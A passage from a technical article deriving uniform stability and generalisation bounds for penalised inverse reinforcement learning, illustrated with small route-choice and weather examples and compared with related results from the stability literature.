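Finally, the derivation assumes that θ̂ is the minimiser. Giordano and colleagues found that common optimisers often stopped while the gradient was still fairly large, and that the approximation then worked poorly, so they switched to a more careful second-order method. Ghosh and colleagues, however, prove that the extra error grows at most in proportion to the distance between the weights used and the true minimiser. In their language-processing experiment with 500 left-out sentences, accuracy declined only gradually as they used earlier and rougher fits. Their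 proof requires the objective to curve upward around the minimum. The penalty guarantees this here, but the constant in the bound again gets worse as the curvature shrinks. With a linear cost function and an exact planner, there's little reason to stop early, and one can check convergence directly using the condition λθ̂ = φ̂ − φ(π̂).

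## How the penalty makes the learned cost function stable

Leaving a −1 trip out of the ten moved the fitted weight from 0.604 to 0.853. Uniform stability needs a limit on the resulting change in loss that holds for every dataset, and the squared penalty provides one:

β ≤ 4B²/(λn)

The argument is the one that Bousquet and Elisseeff used for supervised learning, applied here to the loss ℓ.

### From one demonstration to the loss

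Write φ̂₋ᵢ for the average feature total of the demonstrations other than τᵢ. The full average φ̂ is a weighted mean of φ̂₋ᵢ and φ(τᵢ), so

φ̂ − φ̂₋ᵢ = (φ(τᵢ) − φ̂₋ᵢ)/n

Both vectors on the right have norm at most B. Removing one demonstration therefore moves the average by at most 2B/n.

Each fit satisfies its own optimality condition. For the full data it is ∇J⋆(θ̂) + λθ̂ = φ̂, and without τᵢ it is ∇J⋆(θ̂₋ᵢ) + λθ̂₋ᵢ = φ̂₋ᵢ. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ be the change in the weights. Subtract the second condition from the first and take the inner product with Δ:

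⟨∇J⋆(θ̂) − ∇J⋆(θ̂₋ᵢ), Δ⟩ + λ‖Δ‖² = ⟨φ̂ − φ̂₋ᵢ, Δ⟩

The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so the first term is at least zero and we can drop it. The right-hand side is at most (2B/n)‖Δ‖. Dividing by λ‖Δ‖ gives

‖Δ‖ ≤ 2B/(λn)

This step relies on λ-strong convexity, which means that the objective curves upward at least as fast as (λ/2)‖θ‖² in every direction.

Finally, the gradient of ℓ(θ; τ) is the average feature total of the soft-optimal policy for θ minus φ(τ). Its norm is at most 2B, so the loss on any demonstration changes by at most 2B per unit of movement in θ. Multiplying 2B by 2B/(λn) gives the bound on β.

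We use the bound on features twice, to limit how far the average moves and to limit the slope of the loss. Convexity lets us drop the first term above. The two optimality conditions require both fits to reach their exact minimum. An optimiser that stops early adds an error term, which a later section covers. The subtraction also requires known dynamics, because J⋆ has to be the same function in both fits. If an analyst estimates the transition probabilities from the same demonstrations, each removal also changes J⋆, and the bound needs an extra term.

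The number of states, actions and features doesn't appear in the bound, and neither does η.

We get a second result by squaring the difference of the two conditions instead of taking its inner product with Δ. The cross term is again non-negative, which leaves

‖φ(π̂) − φ(π̂₋ᵢ)‖² + λ²‖Δ‖² ≤ (2B/n)²

where π̂₋ᵢ is the policy fitted without τᵢ. The fitted policy's average features thus move by at most 2B/n for *any* positive λ, however small. With a weak penalty, what can change a lot is the weights, and with them the loss on demonstrations that the policy rarely produces.

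### The ten trips against the worst case

In the two-route example, B = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10, and the worst trip to remove is always one on the less-used route.

| Largest change after one removal | Bound | 8 of 10 on the +1 route | 9 of 10 on the +1 route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average feature | 0.2 | 0.178 | 0.2 |
| Fitted weight | 2 | 0.249 | 0.434 |
| Loss on any trip | 4 | 0.404 | 0.781 |

Only the number of +1 trips matters, so there are eleven possible datasets of ten trips, and we can check them all. The last column shows the worst one, which ties with its mirror image, so the exact uniform stability constant for this problem is 0.78. The bound is about five times larger. It is true but vacuous, meaning it is no smaller than the range of possible losses, because no fit to ten trips here gives any trip a loss above 2.72. With 1,000 trips the bound would be 0.04.

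Nearly all of the slack comes from the step that bounds the weights. In that step we dropped the term containing J⋆, which allows for the case where J⋆ has no curvature between the two fits.

### When chance decides a feature

That assumption can hold exactly. Suppose the only feature records the weather, +1 for a dry trip and −1 for a wet one, and the driver chooses between two routes with the same weather. It rains on one day in a hundred, so the feature averages 0.98 under every policy, and J⋆(θ) = 0.98θ + η log 2, which has no curvature in θ.

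With λ = 0.1, the fitted weight is (φ̂ − 0.98)/0.1. If one of ten recorded trips was wet, φ̂ = 0.8 and the weight is −1.8, which implies a strong liking for rain but results only from bad luck with the weather. Leaving out the wet trip changes the weight to 0.2, a difference of 2, which equals the bound. The loss on a wet trip changes by 3.96, against a bound of 4. As rain becomes rarer, this change in loss approaches 4, so the constant in 4B²/(λn) can't be improved without further assumptions.

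The weather weight has no effect on the fitted policy, because the driver can't change the weather. It would matter if somebody transferred the cost function to a setting where the driver can choose which day to travel.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two weight vectors produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when their difference lies in the null space of the Hessian H, the set of directions in which J⋆ has no curvature. They also prove that this null space is the same for every θ, so an analyst can compute H once, at θ = 0, and remove the null directions from the model before fitting. Here, this would delete the weather feature. Directions with a little curvature would remain, and the weights can still move almost as far along them as the bound allows.

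### Local curvature

If we keep the term with J⋆, the change in the weights has an exact formula:

Δ = (H̄ + λI)⁻¹ (φ̂ − φ̂₋ᵢ)

Here H̄ is the average Hessian along the line between the two fits. The worst-case bound replaces H̄ + λI with λI. In the two-route example with eight +1 trips, the average curvature between the weights 0.604 and 0.853 is 0.614, so the weight moves by 0.178/0.714 ≈ 0.249, while the worst-case bound is 0.178/0.1 ≈ 1.78.

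H̄ depends on the refitted weights, so computing it requires the refit we hoped to avoid. The leave-one-out shortcut uses H at θ̂ instead, which is 0.709. Substituting this for H̄ in the bound gives a maximum movement of 0.2/0.809 ≈ 0.247. The actual movement is slightly larger, 0.249, because J⋆ flattens as the weight grows, so 0.247 is a good estimate but not a bound.

We can turn it into one if we know how fast the curvature can fall. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss is pseudo-self-concordant, which means that its third derivative is at most a constant c times its second. At distance r from θ̂, the curvature in any direction is then at least e^(−cr) times its value at θ̂. Under deterministic dynamics c = 2B/η is enough, provided that B also bounds the feature totals from any step to the end. With random transitions their general constant is T times larger. Let h be the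 smallest eigenvalue of H at θ̂. Averaging the curvature along the line gives

λ‖Δ‖ + (h/c)(1 − e^(−c‖Δ‖)) ≤ 2B/n

The left side increases with ‖Δ‖, so this inequality limits ‖Δ‖. For the ten trips, c = 2 and h = 0.709, so the weight can move by at most 0.32. This limit is much closer to 0.249 than the worst-case value of 2 is, and computing it requires only the original fit and its Hessian. But it holds only for removals from this one dataset. The standard probability bounds based on uniform stability require a constant that covers all datasets, including those whose fits lie where J⋆ is nearly flat.

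### Why entropy isn't enough

The entropy bonus makes J⋆ smooth and gives it curvature in every direction that affects behaviour, but we cannot set λ to zero and rely on η when there are null directions. In the weather example, the objective without the penalty is a sloping line with no minimum.

Directions that do affect behaviour can also be unstable, because the curvature can become very small when the weight is large. In the two-route example the curvature is 1 − tanh²θ, which is 1 at θ = 0, about 0.01 at θ = 3 and about 0.0002 at θ = 5. If a driver almost always takes the same route, the fitted weight is large, and one more or one fewer exception changes it a lot. This is why the exact leave-one-out error with no penalty was infinite when nine of the ten trips were +1.

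A positive λ confines the weights to a ball of radius 2B/λ, and the curvature can't be zero inside it in a direction that affects behaviour. This helps less than it sounds. The radius is 20 for the ten trips, and the exponential inequality guarantees only e^(−40) of the curvature at zero. (The fitted weights here never exceed 1.32, where the curvature is still about 0.25, but we know this only because the example is simple enough to solve.)

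Raising η can even make the fit less stable. The curvature at zero is 1/η, since a noisier expert's choices respond less to a given change in reward. If we refit the ten trips with η = 10, leaving out a −1 trip changes the weight by 0.94 instead of 0.25, and the loss on a −1 trip by 1.26 instead of 0.40.

### Long demonstrations

The bound looks independent of the length of a demonstration, but the length is hidden in B. If the feature vector at each step has norm at most b, a total over T steps can have norm Tb, and the bound becomes

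β ≤ 4b²T²/(λn)

With b = 1, λ = 1, 100 demonstrations and two actions per step, the bound is 4 for demonstrations of 10 steps and 400 for demonstrations of 100 steps. Losses also grow with length, so we should compare the bound with the loss of θ = 0, which at η = 1 is 6.9 for 10 steps and 69 for 100. The bound rises from about 0.6 times that loss to about 6 times.

With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts for 10% less than the one before, so the total never exceeds 10 and the bound stays at 4 for a trip of any length. But discounting also implies that the expert cares little about the end of a long trip, which may be false.

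Averaging the features over the steps gives B = 1 and a bound of 0.04, but most of this improvement comes from a stronger penalty. Dividing the features by T while keeping λ fixed produces the same fit as keeping the totals and multiplying λ by T², which makes the penalty 10,000 times stronger when there are 100 steps. The weights on the averaged features have norm at most 2, so the reward at one step is at most 0.02 in size. If an action affects only its own step's features, the fitted policy chooses between two actions with probabilities no further apart than about 51% and 49%. The cost function is stable because the data barely affect it. Lowering λ enough to make the fit useful also raises β again.

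The T² factor is a worst case. If a demonstration consists of T separate choices that don't affect each other, J⋆ is a sum of T terms and its curvature also grows in proportion to T. If each choice contributes curvature of at least h between the two fits, the weights change by less than 2b/(nh) and the loss changes by less than 4b²T/(nh). This bound grows no faster with T than the loss does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning depended on the square of the horizon, while theirs can be independent of it in favourable cases. The minimum curvature they assume plays the same role as λ in the derivation above, but it's a property of the problem, so the analyst can't choose it.

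*Structure Regularization for Structured Prediction* (Sun, 2014) gives a bound with the same quadratic growth for a related problem, in which a model labels every position in a sequence, such as each word in a sentence with its part of speech. With a squared penalty of strength λ and m training sequences of length n, the bound on how much removing one sequence can change the model's output at a single position is proportional to n²/(λm). Sun concludes that long chains of dependence cause a kind of overfitting that ordinary weight penalties can hardly fix.

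His remedy is to cut each training sequence at random into α pieces, which divides the bound by α². But that bound is for removing one piece. Removing a whole sequence means removing α pieces one after another, which multiplies the bound by α, so the net reduction is only a factor of α. For demonstrations, only this smaller reduction would apply, because the pieces of one trip aren't independent of each other. Cutting also hides from the model any behaviour that makes sense only over the whole trip, such as a detour to avoid a jam further on.

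### Maximum margin planning

The derivation doesn't need entropy. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich's maximum margin planning, from 2006, looks for weights under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative, by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. In the notation used here its loss is

max over π of { ⟨θ, φ(π)⟩ + m(π, τ) } − ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩

where m(π, τ) measures the difference between the policy and the demonstration, for example by the expected number of steps on which they disagree. This is a structured hinge loss, an extension of the loss used in support vector machines to outputs with many parts. Like J⋆, it is convex, and a squared penalty again makes the objective λ-strongly convex. It has kinks, but at a kink we can use a subgradient, the slope of any line that touches the function there and stays below it.

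One thing does change. In the entropy-regularised fit, every demonstration's gradient contains the same average feature total φ(π̂), which cancels when we compare one demonstration with the others. With a margin, each demonstration has its own strongest rival policy, and nothing cancels. The slopes for two demonstrations can differ by 4B instead of 2B. The weights then move by at most 4B/(λn), and the bound doubles to

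β ≤ 8B²/(λn)

*Fine-grained Generalization Analysis of Structured Output Prediction* (Mustafa, Lei and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for supervised problems such as tagging and translation. For m examples, features of norm at most κ and a margin parameter ρ, it obtains 16κ²/(mρ²λ). The constant is larger because the proof uses the strong convexity of only one of the two objectives, not because it replaces an example instead of removing it. Using the strong convexity of both objectives would halve the constant, which would then agree with the 8 above at ρ = 1.

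The lemma as printed omits λ from the denominator, though the proof in the appendix includes it. The proof also treats the loss as convex, but capping the hinge at the largest possible labelling error makes it non-convex. The uncapped hinge used in maximum margin planning is convex.

Earlier bounds for structured prediction grew at least with the square root of the number of possible labels. Mustafa and colleagues remove this dependence from their bounds on the average error, which is the part of their result that matters most for planning. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon, so a bound that grew with that number would be useless for all but the shortest demonstrations. A stability bound depends on the trajectories only through how far their features can differ.

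### Why an L1 penalty breaks the argument

An L1 penalty of strength μ leaves few nonzero weights, so people can read the resulting cost function. The penalty is convex but not strongly convex, because it is linear away from zero. The inequality for Δ therefore has no λ‖Δ‖² term and does not bound the change.

In the weather example, a single demonstration determines whether the problem has a solution. With μ = 0.1 and one wet trip in ten, the objective is 0.18θ + 0.1|θ| plus a constant, which decreases without bound as θ goes to minus infinity, so no solution exists. Without the wet trip, the objective is −0.02θ + 0.1|θ| plus a constant, which has its minimum at θ = 0.

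More data doesn't prevent this. With 61 wet trips in 1,010, rain is just frequent enough to send the weight to minus infinity, and removing one wet trip brings it back to zero. Under a squared penalty with λ = 0.1, removing that trip would move the weight by about 0.02.

With deterministic dynamics, the feature total along a null direction doesn't vary between trajectories, so this failure can't occur. An L1 fit may well be stable there, but its stability comes from the curvature of J⋆, and no constant that depends only on B, n and μ covers every problem.

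*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) does prove a guarantee for an L1 method, but in a different way. It assumes that the expert's policy is known and optimal, and uses data only to estimate the transition probabilities. The method picks the reward function with the smallest L1 norm for which, in every state, the expert's action beats every other action by at least 1 in the long-run value of the next state.

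The key assumption is strict separability: some reward function of L1 norm 1 must make the expert's action better in every state by at least a positive amount s. If the estimation error in the value comparisons is at most s/2, the learned reward function makes the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics. The number of samples required grows with the square of the number of states (times a logarithm) and with 1/s². If s is zero, even the smallest estimation error can leave a reward of zero as the only solution, and no finite number of samples is enough.

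The separation s protects Komanduru and Honorio's method from small changes in the data, as λ protects the fit here. An analyst can choose λ, but s is a fact about the environment and the expert, and they acknowledge that it may be hard to determine in practice. Their guarantee also concerns correctness. Their theorem would still hold if two slightly different datasets led to two quite different sparse reward functions that both made the expert's policy optimal, but uniform stability would not.

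An analyst who wants sparse weights can add an L1 penalty to the squared one. The L1 penalty is convex, so it adds another non-negative term to the inequality for Δ, which we can drop along with the one from J⋆. The bound 4B²/(λn) still holds, where λ is the strength of the squared penalty alone.

### Penalising the policy instead

*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) obtains stability by penalising a policy. An agent trains on N environments and then has to do well in a new one from the same source, so leave-one-out here means leaving out a whole environment. The policy can depend on everything the agent has seen so far in the current environment, and the penalty is a squared norm of the action probabilities after each possible history.

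They show that some such restriction is necessary by constructing a problem in which the best unpenalised policy for 2^T training environments (T is again the horizon) still has a good chance of performing clearly worse than the true optimum.

Total cost isn't convex in the policy, so they can't use the derivation above. They show instead that the penalised objective has *quadratic growth*, meaning that moving away from the minimiser raises the objective by at least a constant times the squared distance. This is weaker than strong convexity, because it restricts the function only relative to its minimum, but they prove that it is enough for stability if the loss can't change too quickly. For the inverse reinforcement learning fit, the same argument would give a bound of 8B²/(λn), twice the bound obtained using convexity.

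For their own problem, with costs of at most C per step and |A| actions, the expected penalised cost in any environment changes by at most

2D²C²T²|A| / (λN)

when one training environment is removed. The factor T² is familiar. The constant D is new, and it can be far larger. It limits how much more likely any history can be in one environment than in another under the same policy. If the probability of a single transition can differ by a factor of q between environments, then D can be as large as q^T. Even for q = 1.1 and 50 steps, D can reach 117, and D² is nearly 14,000.

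D appears because the penalty applies to a history in proportion to how often the training environments produce it. If they almost never produce a history, the penalty there is almost zero, and the policy after that history can change completely. The left-out environment might produce the same history all the time. Tamar and colleagues point out that no uniform guarantee is possible if a test environment can reach situations that never occur in training.

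The exponent in D is much smaller if environments differ only in states that the agent visits at most a few times per episode. If there are finitely many possible environments, each with probability at least p, the bound doesn't depend on D and is 4C²T²|A|/(λNp) plus a term that shrinks exponentially with N. This bound holds for a weaker form of stability, which averages over datasets and tests only on the environment that was removed.

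Inverse reinforcement learning with a squared penalty on θ needs no such constant. The same few weights determine the reward in every state, so the penalty on them is equally strong whether or not the demonstrations visited a given state. Each demonstration's feature total is also at most B.

The entropy bonus is also a penalty on the policy, but the data play different roles in the two problems. In Tamar and colleagues' problem, the data determine the costs that the policy trades off against the penalty. In the fit here, the data set a target for the policy's average features, and as λ goes to zero the policy has to match that target however large η is.

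## From stability to a bound on the expected loss

Uniform stability limits how much one demonstration can change the loss. An analyst wants to know how far the expected loss can exceed the training loss or the leave-one-out error when all n demonstrations are drawn at random. It is easy to prove a bound on this difference that holds on average over datasets. A bound that holds for at least 95% of datasets is more useful, but it is often too large to be informative with a few dozen demonstrations.

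### The average gap

The gap between expected and training loss is ⟨θ̂, φ̂ − φ_E⟩. Its average equals the average of ⟨θ̂ − θ̄, φ̂ − φ_E⟩, where θ̄ is the fit to the true feature average φ_E. The argument that limited the change in the weights after a removal also limits the distance between θ̂ and θ̄:

‖θ̂ − θ̄‖ ≤ ‖φ̂ − φ_E‖ / λ

So θ̂ is a 1/λ-Lipschitz function of φ̂, which means that moving the average features by some distance moves the weights by at most 1/λ times as much. It follows that the average gap is at most the average of ‖φ̂ − φ_E‖²/λ. If Σ is the covariance matrix of a single demonstration's feature total, the mean squared distance between φ̂ and φ_E is tr(Σ)/n, and therefore

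0 ≤ average gap ≤ tr(Σ)/(λn)

The trace never exceeds B². By a general theorem, the average gap of a uniformly stable procedure is at most its stability constant. Here that would give a bound of 4B²/(λn), which is at least four times as large.

For a driver who takes the +1 route on 80% of trips, Σ is 0.64, and the bound for ten trips with λ = 0.1 is also 0.64. The true average gap is 0.084. The bound is again loose mostly because it ignores curvature. Replacing λ with H + λ ≈ 0.809 in the formula gives 0.079, which is an approximation and no longer a bound.

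### Hypothesis stability

Large positive and negative errors on different datasets could cancel in the average. To limit the error on most datasets, we can bound its mean square and apply Chebyshev's inequality. If the mean square is v, the magnitude of the error exceeds √(v/δ) with probability at most δ.

This needs only a mild form of stability. A fitting procedure has hypothesis stability β₁ if the average of

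|ℓ(θ̂; τ) − ℓ(θ̂₋ᵢ; τ)|

over random datasets and a random new demonstration τ is at most β₁. Uniform stability demands the same limit for every dataset and every τ, so β₁ is never larger than β. Devroye and Wagner used hypothesis stability in the 1970s to bound the error of leave-one-out estimates, and Bousquet and Elisseeff give the result in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ leave-one-out error + √((M² + 6Mnβ₁)/(2nδ))

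where M is the range of the loss.

For the fit with a squared penalty, we can bound β₁ using the typical spread of the demonstrations instead of their worst-case spread. Removing a random demonstration moves the weights by at most √(tr(Σ)/(n(n − 1)))/λ on average, and the loss changes by at most 2B per unit of movement. If the expert's trips are very similar, the resulting bound on β₁ is far below 4B²/(λn).

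Kearns and Ron (1999), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, argue that any nontrivial bound on the error of a leave-one-out estimate must rely on some notion of stability. They consider hypothesis stability a rather strong requirement, which earlier work had established mostly for nearest-neighbour and similar local methods. Hypothesis stability follows automatically when a squared penalty is added to a convex loss.

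If we assume a true share of 80%, an exact calculation for the ten trips gives a β₁ of about 0.056, compared with 0.78 for the exact uniform constant. The bound is still useless because, with M = 2.72 and δ = 0.05, it adds 4.1 to the leave-one-out error, which is more than the largest loss that any fit to ten trips can give. The M² term alone contributes 2.72, because √(M²/(2nδ)) is at least M whenever n is 1/(2δ) or less. A Chebyshev bound also loosens quickly as the analyst asks for more confidence, since δ appears as 1/√δ. The bound is also difficult to use in practice because β₁ depends on the unknown source of the demonstrations.

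### The uniform stability bound

Uniform stability, which the analyst can calculate in advance, replaces 1/√δ in the bound with √(ln(1/δ)). This follows from McDiarmid's inequality: if a quantity depends on n independent inputs, and changing any one of them changes the quantity by at most c, then the quantity exceeds its average by more than c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ.

Take the quantity to be the expected loss minus the leave-one-out error, and replace one demonstration with another. This amounts to one removal and one addition, so the expected loss changes by at most 2β. In the leave-one-out error, n − 1 of the terms use the replaced demonstration for fitting, and each of these changes by at most 2β. The remaining term uses it for testing and can change by M, which contributes M/n to the average. So c = 4β + M/n. The average of the whole quantity is at most β, because it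 compares a fit to n demonstrations with a fit to n − 1. Putting these together gives the bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ leave-one-out error + β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The version for training loss has 2β in place of the single β. (Strictly, the refits use n − 1 demonstrations, so their stability constant is larger by a factor of n/(n − 1). The difference is 2% for 50 demonstrations.)

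For the ten trips, the bound β ≤ 4 makes the added terms 67. Even the exact constant of 0.78 makes them 13.9, so a better estimate of β would not be enough to make the bound on the expected loss useful. The proof makes this bound loose in two ways. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which allows for changes from all n demonstrations and so multiplies β by a factor of order √n. It also adds the change in the expected loss to the change in the leave-one-out error, which allows for the two moving in opposite directions. For this loss they mostly move together, because J⋆(θ̂) is part of both.

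### Bounding the average features directly

The gap identity removes J⋆ before any probability enters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap is at most ‖θ̂‖ times ‖φ̂ − φ_E‖, and the second factor is just the error of an average of n independent vectors. That error is at most B/√n on average, and replacing one demonstration changes it by at most 2B/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

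expected loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ̂‖ (B/√n)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

This argument does not use stability. The random event involves only φ̂, so the inequality holds for all weights at once and stays valid if the analyst picks λ after looking at the data, whereas the stability bounds need a λ fixed in advance.

For the ten trips, ‖θ̂‖ = 0.604 and the added term is 0.66, so the expected loss is at most 1.16 with 95% confidence. Since the feature takes only two values, we can get a tighter bound from the exact binomial distribution. If a driver takes the +1 route in eight of ten recorded trips, their true share of trips on that route is at least 49.3%, with the same confidence. The gap is then at most 0.37 and the expected loss at most 0.87. This is still above the loss of 0.693 at θ = 0, because we can't rule out from ten trips that the driver takes each route about equally often.

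### Sharper bounds from the same stability

Could a better proof get more out of β? Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, prove two improvements. They measure stability by *replacing* a data point, and write γ for the largest resulting change in any loss. In general γ can be as large as 2β. For the fit here, a replacement moves φ̂ by at most 2B/n, so γ satisfies the same bound as β, namely 4B²/(λn). For a loss with range M, their results are

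mean square of the gap ≤ 16γ² + 2M²/n

and, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ 8√((2Mγ + M²/n) ln(8/δ))

The proof of the second inequality uses an idea from differential privacy, which studies how to publish results that hardly depend on any one person's data. In the proof, we run the fit on many hypothetical independent datasets and select a run whose gap is close to the largest. If the selection hardly depends on any single data point, the selected gap is small on average. The largest gap is then also small on average, which can happen only if large gaps are rare.

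The same two researchers later proved a bound of order γ log(n) log(n/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n). Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave a shorter proof and reduced log(n/δ) to log(1/δ). They also proved that their result cannot be improved by more than a logarithmic factor without using further properties of the random variables involved. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves a matching lower bound of order γ + M/√n. Two papers from 2026, *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* and *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, continue this work.

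These lower limits concern stable procedures in general. The inverse reinforcement learning loss has the further property that its gap is linear in the sampling error, and the direct bound uses this.

### Fifty demonstrations

To compare the bounds on a more realistic problem, take n = 50 demonstrations of T = 10 steps with four actions per step, deterministic dynamics, B = 1, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The cost function θ = 0, which ignores the data, has loss ηT log 4 ≈ 1.39 on every demonstration.

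The range M depends on how large the weights can get, which is limited in two ways. First, ‖θ̂‖ ≤ 2B/λ. Second, the penalised training loss is no higher at θ̂ than at θ = 0, and under deterministic dynamics the training loss is never negative, so (λ/2)‖θ̂‖² ≤ 1.39. The smaller of the two limits on ‖θ̂‖ is 5.27 for λ = 0.1, 1.67 for λ = 1 and 0.2 for λ = 10. A loss is at most 2B‖θ̂‖ + 1.39, and substituting the smaller limit for ‖θ̂‖ gives M.

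| | Added to | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, at most | training loss | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Direct bound on the average features | training loss | 2.6 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Uniform stability (Bousquet and Elisseeff) | leave-one-out error | 30.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| Hypothesis stability, with β₁ = β | leave-one-out error | 24.5 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean square (Feldman and Vondrak) with Chebyshev | training loss | 17.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
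| High probability (Feldman and Vondrak) | training loss | 84 | 20 | 5.5 |
| *For comparison: range M* | | 11.9 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| *For comparison: largest possible improvement on θ = 0* | | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.4 |

At λ = 0.1, the uniform stability bound is vacuous because it adds 30.6 to the leave-one-out error, and no loss can exceed 11.9. Nearly all of the 30.6 comes from 4nβ multiplied by a square root. The factor 4nβ equals 16B²/λ = 160 for any number of demonstrations n, so only the square root shrinks as n grows, and it is still 0.17 at n = 50.

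At λ = 10 the added 0.59 is well below M, so the bound is no longer vacuous in that sense. But the penalty now limits the norm of the weights to 0.2. Since J⋆ is convex, weights this small can lower a demonstration's loss by at most 2B‖θ̂‖ = 0.4 from its value at θ = 0. This is less than the added 0.59, so the bound can't show that the fitted cost function has a lower expected loss than one that ignores the data. With 50 demonstrations, the added term is larger than the greatest possible improvement at every λ.

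Using γ instead of β changes the factor 4 in the bound to 2 and lowers the three figures to 16.7, 2.3 and 0.46, the last of which is still above 0.4. Reducing the slack of the original bound to 0.1 at λ = 1 would take about 64,000 demonstrations, compared with about 3,300 for the direct bound.

The newer bounds are worse than the old one in most of these cells because their constants are large, but they scale better. The direct bound is the only high-probability bound in the table that could certify a real improvement at this sample size. The figures shown for it are its worst case, whereas an analyst would use the norm of the fitted weights.

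The average gap looks much better than everything else because it leaves out ⟨θ̄, φ̂ − φ_E⟩, which averages to zero but is typically of order 1/√n in any one dataset. This part of the gap measures whether the sample happened to contain demonstrations that score well under θ̄, and stability does not remove that sampling variation. The other part, ⟨θ̂ − θ̄, φ̂ − φ_E⟩, is only of order 1/(λn).

This split is also useful when transitions are random. The training loss can then be negative, so the comparison with θ = 0 no longer limits ‖θ̂‖, and at λ = 0.1 the direct bound rises from 2.6 to 9.8. But the expected loss is never negative, so the comparison still limits ‖θ̄‖ to 5.27. Bounding the two parts separately, with half of δ for each, gives a bound of 4.8.

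### How weak the penalty may be

An analyst with more data would like to relax the penalty so that it distorts the fit less. But if λ falls too quickly as n grows, the slack in each bound stops shrinking. The table gives the limiting rate for each bound under the present loss with deterministic dynamics, where M grows in proportion to 1/√λ for small λ.

| Bound | Order of the slack | λ must shrink more slowly than |
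|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability, 2002 | 1/(λ√n) | 1/√n |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | 1/(λ^(3/4) √n) | 1/n^(2/3) |
| Bousquet and colleagues | (log n)/(λn) + 1/√(λn) | (log n)/n |
| Direct bound | 1/√(λn) | 1/n |
| Average gap | 1/(λn) | 1/n |

If the range of the loss stays fixed, the exponent 2/3 in the second row becomes 1. The lecture notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* state the first row's condition in terms of the stability constant, which must shrink faster than 1/√n.

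The limit in the first row matters because it excludes the penalty that an analyst would most like to use. Compare θ̂ with any fixed weights θ. Since θ̂ minimises the penalised training loss, its expected loss exceeds that of θ, on average over datasets, by at most

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + tr(Σ)/(λn)

A larger λ raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at λ = √(2 tr(Σ)/n)/‖θ‖, which is of order 1/√n. Feldman and Vondrak likewise observe that, for penalised convex problems in general, the best expected error is achieved with a stability constant of order 1/√n, at which the 2002 bound is vacuous.

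In the example with 50 demonstrations, suppose tr(Σ) = 1 and the comparison weights have norm 2. The λ that minimises the bound is then 0.1, and the fit's expected loss is on average at most 0.4 above that of the comparison weights. At this λ, the uniform stability bound adds 30.6.

### A faster rate where the loss curves

Apart from the average gap, all the slack so far shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a rate of 1/n with high probability and without a penalty, but for the *excess* loss L(θ̂) − L(θ⋆), where θ⋆ has the smallest expected loss among all weights in a ball of fixed radius. The sampling error ⟨θ⋆, φ̂ − φ_E⟩ affects the sample loss of both θ̂ and θ⋆, so it cancels when their losses are compared.

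Let H⋆ be the Hessian of J⋆ at θ⋆ and h⋆ its smallest eigenvalue, which they assume to be positive. The two optimality conditions give

κ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖²_H ≤ ⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, φ̂ − φ_E⟩

where the norm on the left weights each direction by its curvature in H⋆, and κ = 1 − 1/e. The right-hand side is at most the length of θ̂ − θ⋆ in that norm times the length of φ̂ − φ_E in the norm weighted by the inverse of H⋆. Dividing by the common factor bounds the error in the weights by the sampling noise over κ. Since θ̂ has the lower training loss, the excess loss is also at most ⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, φ̂ − φ_E⟩, and substituting the bound on θ̂ − θ⋆ leaves the *square* of the noise. The noise is of order 1/√n, so its square is of order 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is at most a constant times

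d⋆ log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(h⋆n²)

The effective dimension d⋆ = tr(ΣH⋆⁻¹) is the trace from the leave-one-out shortcut, without the penalty and with true values in place of estimates. As before, it equals η times the number of weights d if the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some weights in the class. Random transitions increase it, but it never exceeds B²/h⋆.

In large samples, the average excess loss is close to d⋆/(2n) and the average gap is close to d⋆/n. Half of the gap arises because θ̂ has a higher loss than θ⋆ on new demonstrations, and the other half because it has a lower loss than θ⋆ on the demonstrations used to fit it. For the driver with a true share of 80%, d⋆ = 1, so ten trips should give an average excess loss of about 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the average is 0.038. Without a penalty or a limit on the weights, the average would be infinite, since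 about one sample in nine contains only +1 trips.

The inequality with κ holds only near θ⋆, where the curvature stays within a factor of e of its value at θ⋆. The theorem therefore requires enough demonstrations to put θ̂ in that region. With deterministic dynamics and the constants from the proof, one of the requirements is

n ≥ 32B²d⋆ log(2/δ) / (κ²η²h⋆)

We can work out what this means for the example of 50 demonstrations. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal, so that d⋆ = ηd. The d eigenvalues of H⋆ add up to at most B²/η, so h⋆ is at most B²/(ηd). Both B and η cancel, and at δ = 0.05 the requirement is at least

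n ≥ 295d²

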